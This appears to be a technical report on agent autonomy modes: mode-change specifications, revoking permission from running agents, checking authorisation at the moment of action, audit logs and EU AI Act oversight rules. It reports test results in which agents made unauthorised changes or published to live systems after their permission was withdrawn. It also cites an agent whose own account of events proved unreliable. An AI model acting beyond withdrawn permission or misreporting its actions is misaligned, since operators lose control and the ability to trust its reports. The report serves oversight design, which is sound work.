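### A specification for one mode change

The shared-server agent can change from ask first to automatic review, in which a classifier replaces the operator. In the original design, the operator could make this change whenever the classifier was running, but an update could make it too. A fuller specification would draw on failures in other systems.

| Part | Rule | Problem it addresses |
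|---|---|---|
| Permitted initiators | Only the operator, using a control that the agent can't reach | Cursor's agent left plan mode after misreading a remark |
| Conditions | The classifier and the log are working, and the backup is less than a day old | A classifier may not recognise the one folder that matters |
| Rules gained or lost | The classifier reviews every change; the software suspends any allow rule that would bypass it | Claude Code users had rules that let the agent run any Python program |
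| Actions in progress | Requests already on screen still need the operator; a command that is running may finish | A late decision could take effect in the wrong mode |
| Display | Every connected device shows the mode and what it allows | A phone showed the previous mode |
| Expiry | When the task ends, after four hours, or when the software or AI model changes | People forget which mode they left a system in |
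| Way back | One key press, at any time; the screen lists any allow rules that return | Switching Claude Code back to Manual can revive broad rules |

The backup condition is new here, since the original design required a backup only for unrestricted mode. The software can check the backup's date itself, so the condition needs no attention from the operator.

The expiry time is a matter of judgement. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a proposal about agents that act inside people's online accounts, recommends telling users how long access lasts and keeping permission for one task from becoming general permission. Four hours should be enough for a clean-up, and the limit stops the agent from still deleting files a week later. If the time runs out while nobody is logged in, the agent switches to read-only, as it does when the classifier fails. Some operators will return to an unfinished job and set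 a longer limit next time.

A designer could check this specification with a model checker before anyone writes the software. The rule about actions in progress needs more than model checking, because it depends on programs outside the agent.

### Stopping work that has already begun

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether pausing, rejecting, cancelling and timing out stop an agent's actions in six widely used frameworks (toolkits for building agents). All six failed in some way. Five can ask for approval before an action, but in all five, another action from the same step could go ahead while the first was waiting for an answer, so a rejection could come too late. Cancelled actions sometimes took effect after the framework had reported the cancellation.

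When real models chose the actions, the approval fault occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs, on tasks Khan had written to create the conditions for it. In more ordinary customer-service tasks, the fault didn't show up because the models made one change at a time, so it would be easy to miss in testing. Khan's remedy is a separate program that every action must pass through. It blocked all the failures found in the tests and added about a millisecond per action, but it can't stop an action that bypasses it.

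An agent can also leave work behind. Suppose the agent schedules a deletion for two in the morning, and the operator presses stop at six in the evening. The agent's program exits, but the server's scheduler still deletes the folder. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose a way to withdraw permission from such leftovers:

1. The system records that the old permission has ended, so that nothing can issue new permissions under it.
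2. Every service that could still carry out an action installs a barrier against requests that rely on the old permission.
3. The system accounts for every message between services, because one may be in transit while both services look idle.

The outcome is "stopped", "not stopped" or "unknown", and a timeout never counts as "stopped". The same rule would be good for the display, since an operator who sees "stopped" will probably leave the system unattended.

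In Zhu and Wang's tests, a scheduled action still went through in both runs when the task was cancelled, and also when the first step was taken without the barriers. The software blocked the action in two runs with barriers, one run after a restart and one with an outdated process. This small test of their own software demonstrates the problem convincingly, but it doesn't show how well the remedy would work across many companies' services. If a service offered no way to query or block pending work, the result would remain "unknown".

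*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) addresses the same problem through contracts, proposing that withdrawing an agent's authority should also cancel the credentials of every agent it has started. This would cut off new access without the agents' cooperation. But as Zhu and Wang point out, a service that has already accepted a job may never check the credential again. Cancelling every downstream credential can also go too far, because a shared agent may be doing work for someone else who still permits it.

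Some effects can't be undone. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that withdrawing access can't retrieve information that has already reached its recipient, and concludes that revocation should depend on how far an operation has progressed. For the shared server, that means cancelling deletions that haven't started, letting a running command finish, and telling the operator about any commands that finished just before the change.

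### Checking permission at the moment of action

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested what agents do when their permission changes partway through a task. The instructions allowed each agent to make a change only while its approval and the facts behind it still held. The researcher then withdrew the approval or changed one of those facts. Some agents got no signal, some got a notice, and others had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how many runs ended in an unauthorised change when nothing outside the agent prevented it.

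| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's interface refused some of the requests. The first column makes the models look more careless than they were, because in most of those runs they could not have discovered the change. In 14 of the 36, their ordinary tools could have revealed it, but GPT still went ahead in eight of those and Sonnet in nine.

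The status tool helped GPT, which used it in 34 runs, but the other models used it much less often. The software should therefore notify an agent when its mode changes, rather than rely only on the agent to check. Even a notice can arrive too late. Of Qwen's 15 unauthorised changes, 12 came from runs in which it had already sent the request.

The receiving service prevented all of them by checking approval at the moment of the write. This result was guaranteed because the service and the scoring applied the same rule, so it doesn't show that anyone would write the right rule in practice. When the software checked approval slightly earlier, changes still went through if permission was withdrawn between the check and the write. The check and the write therefore have to form a single step that nothing can interrupt. Checking this way added less than a millisecond on average to a process that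 took about 50 milliseconds.

Another test measured whether agents based on GPT, Fable and Sonnet would publish a bug fix after losing permission to do so. They published to the live system in all 12 runs without a permission check and in none of the 12 runs with one. In 11 of the runs with a check, the agent published to a test area instead, which its instructions allowed. Giving an agent a permitted alternative seems a useful part of any fallback, though 12 runs on two bugs is weak evidence.

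Continuous authorisation applies the same idea to an agent's whole set of permissions. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, software uses current evidence to keep recalculating what an agent may do, and numbers each new set of permissions. For example, a trading agent queues an order under number 41. Market conditions then move outside the range in which the agent was tested, so its limit falls and the number becomes 42. The gateway rejects the order when it arrives because it still carries the old number.

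The author tested this only with simulated trades and a gateway on the same computer. It also depends on the software detecting that conditions have changed. Permissions can rise again without a new human decision, up to a ceiling the owner has set, which may be more freedom than some owners expect to give.

### Should lowering autonomy always be easier than raising it?

In the design Yang (2026) proposes in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, a mode change that reduces an agent's authority can happen immediately, but one that expands it needs the owner's approval. Yang has not built this design. Weber and Taneja's rule is similar. Such a rule makes sense for most software, because lowering autonomy by mistake usually wastes time, while raising it by mistake can destroy something.

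Suddenly withdrawing autonomy can also be dangerous. If a Tesla stops steering on a bend, the driver may not know it. This is why UN Regulation 157 requires a car to keep driving itself for a while after a normal takeover request.

It can happen to an agent too. Suppose the agent on the shared server turns off the nightly backup to reorganise the backup disk, planning to turn it back on afterwards. Halfway through, the operator switches the agent to read-only. It can no longer do any damage, but it can't restart the backup either, and the firm may not find out until it needs one. In a factory the danger would be more immediate. Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that saves code under version control, where people can reverse a change, with one that sends control commands to a chemical plant, where they can't. Cutting off the plant's agent mid-sequence might leave a valve open.

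A better rule is that lowering autonomy should always be easy to start, but need not take full effect at once. The agent immediately loses permission to begin anything new, but it can still take a short list of finishing steps, such as restarting the backup, within a time limit. The designer has to write that list in advance, because an agent that could decide what counted as unfinished could keep working indefinitely. The operator should still have an emergency stop that cuts off everything, with a warning of what will remain undone.

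Making autonomy harder to raise usually means adding a confirmation to the mode change, which happens much less often than individual actions. An operator who raises the agent's autonomy twice a day would see two extra questions, and automatic review might spare them a hundred others. People approve most confirmations without much thought, as Anthropic's testers did, but that is a stronger objection to confirming every action than to confirming mode changes.

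People won't read a question just because it is rare, so it should require a real choice. For example, the operator could choose the folder and the time limit, with neither filled in beforehand. That is harder to do absent-mindedly than pressing "yes". *Delegation Rights* also recommends separate confirmation for deleting important data. This extra step should be reserved for deletions nobody can undo, or it will bring back the problem that automatic review was meant to solve.

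### What a log record should contain

Suppose the firm ignored the specification and let updates change the agent's mode. This is an invented record of one such change.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 17:42:08 |
| Old and new mode | Ask first to automatic review |
| Initiator | Configuration: update 4.2, which the supplier installed |
| Reason | New default; the operator had never chosen a mode |
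| Versions | Agent program 4.2, with the exact versions of the agent's model and the classifier |
| Rules in force | Classifier reviews changes; no rule protects the archive |
| Pending action | None |
| Operator acknowledgement | None yet |

The record should list the rules the software actually applied. A copy of the settings file isn't enough. In Claude Code, for example, that file still lists rules that auto mode has suspended. The record should also include the versions, because the same mode can behave differently after an update. The acknowledgement must be a separate, later entry linked to the first, because nobody should be able to edit a record once the software has written it.

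The rest of the log for that afternoon is short.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:41:50 | Operator approves the deletion of some old installation files |
| 17:42:08 | Mode changes from ask first to automatic review |
| 17:42:11 | Agent proposes deleting the folder of tax records |
| 17:42:13 | Classifier allows it |
| 17:42:14 | Server deletes the folder |
| 17:58:30 | Operator acknowledges the new mode |

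If the record omitted the initiator and reason, an investigator would probably blame the operator, who was at the keyboard 18 seconds before the change, had just answered a prompt, and might well have been tired of answering them. The late acknowledgement suggests that the operator didn't choose the new mode, but someone who had chosen it could also have left the notice on the screen for a quarter of an hour. The initiator field shows that an update made the change, so the questions are why the supplier raised autonomy by default and why the firm allowed it.

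The pending-action field shows that the request to delete the tax records was not yet on the screen at 17:42:08. If it had been, the software would have broken its own rule by not sending it to the operator. Instead, the agent proposed the deletion three seconds later, and the classifier wrongly allowed it.

The agent must not be able to write or delete these records. Its own account of events is unreliable, as SaaStr found with Replit's agent, and it might delete a large old log file simply because its job is to free up space. In Yang's design, the log belongs to a separate administrator account, and the agent can't act if the record is incomplete. With this design, the log should be on another machine, because otherwise a full disk could block new records and stop the agent from freeing up space. Sealing each record, as Gubrud and Altmann proposed for weapons, would also reveal tampering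 by people.

A log of this deletion would come too late to save the folder, since even an alarm at 17:42:08 would have given the operator only six seconds. Preventing the loss depends on the specification, which would have blocked the update's change, and on the backup. The log would help the firm find the right backup and help the supplier fix the default before the same thing happened elsewhere. NHTSA could identify Tesla's accidental overrides only because it had enough data about what the cars and drivers had been doing. Software can also act on the log while the agent is running, for example by returning the agent to ask-first mode if nobody acknowledges a mode change within a few minutes.

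### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require logs for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It exempts military systems and leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own safety laws. An ordinary coding agent counts as high-risk only if someone uses it for one of the purposes the Act lists. The Act therefore won't directly govern most of the systems in the comparison table, but it is the broadest law on the subject.

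High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 12*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires them to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system's operation and the system after its sale. Suppliers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*.

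The list does not mention mode changes. Many would surely be relevant to identifying risks, but a supplier could argue that a log of inputs, outputs and errors was enough. The Act sets out minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These fields include the start and end of each use and the identity of the people who verified the result. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary event logs are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or how people exercised oversight. The invented log supports that view, because it would still have every technical event in the right order if the initiator were missing.

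Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that halts it in a safe state. The safe-state requirement fits the backup example, since an immediate halt is not always safe. Organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

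None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. One reason was a delay in the technical standards that companies could follow to show compliance. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

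Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether a new default mode would count as a significant design change. An update that changes one line in a settings file could transfer the review of every action from a person to a classifier. That would affect oversight more than most new features do, so regulators would do well to treat it as a significant change.
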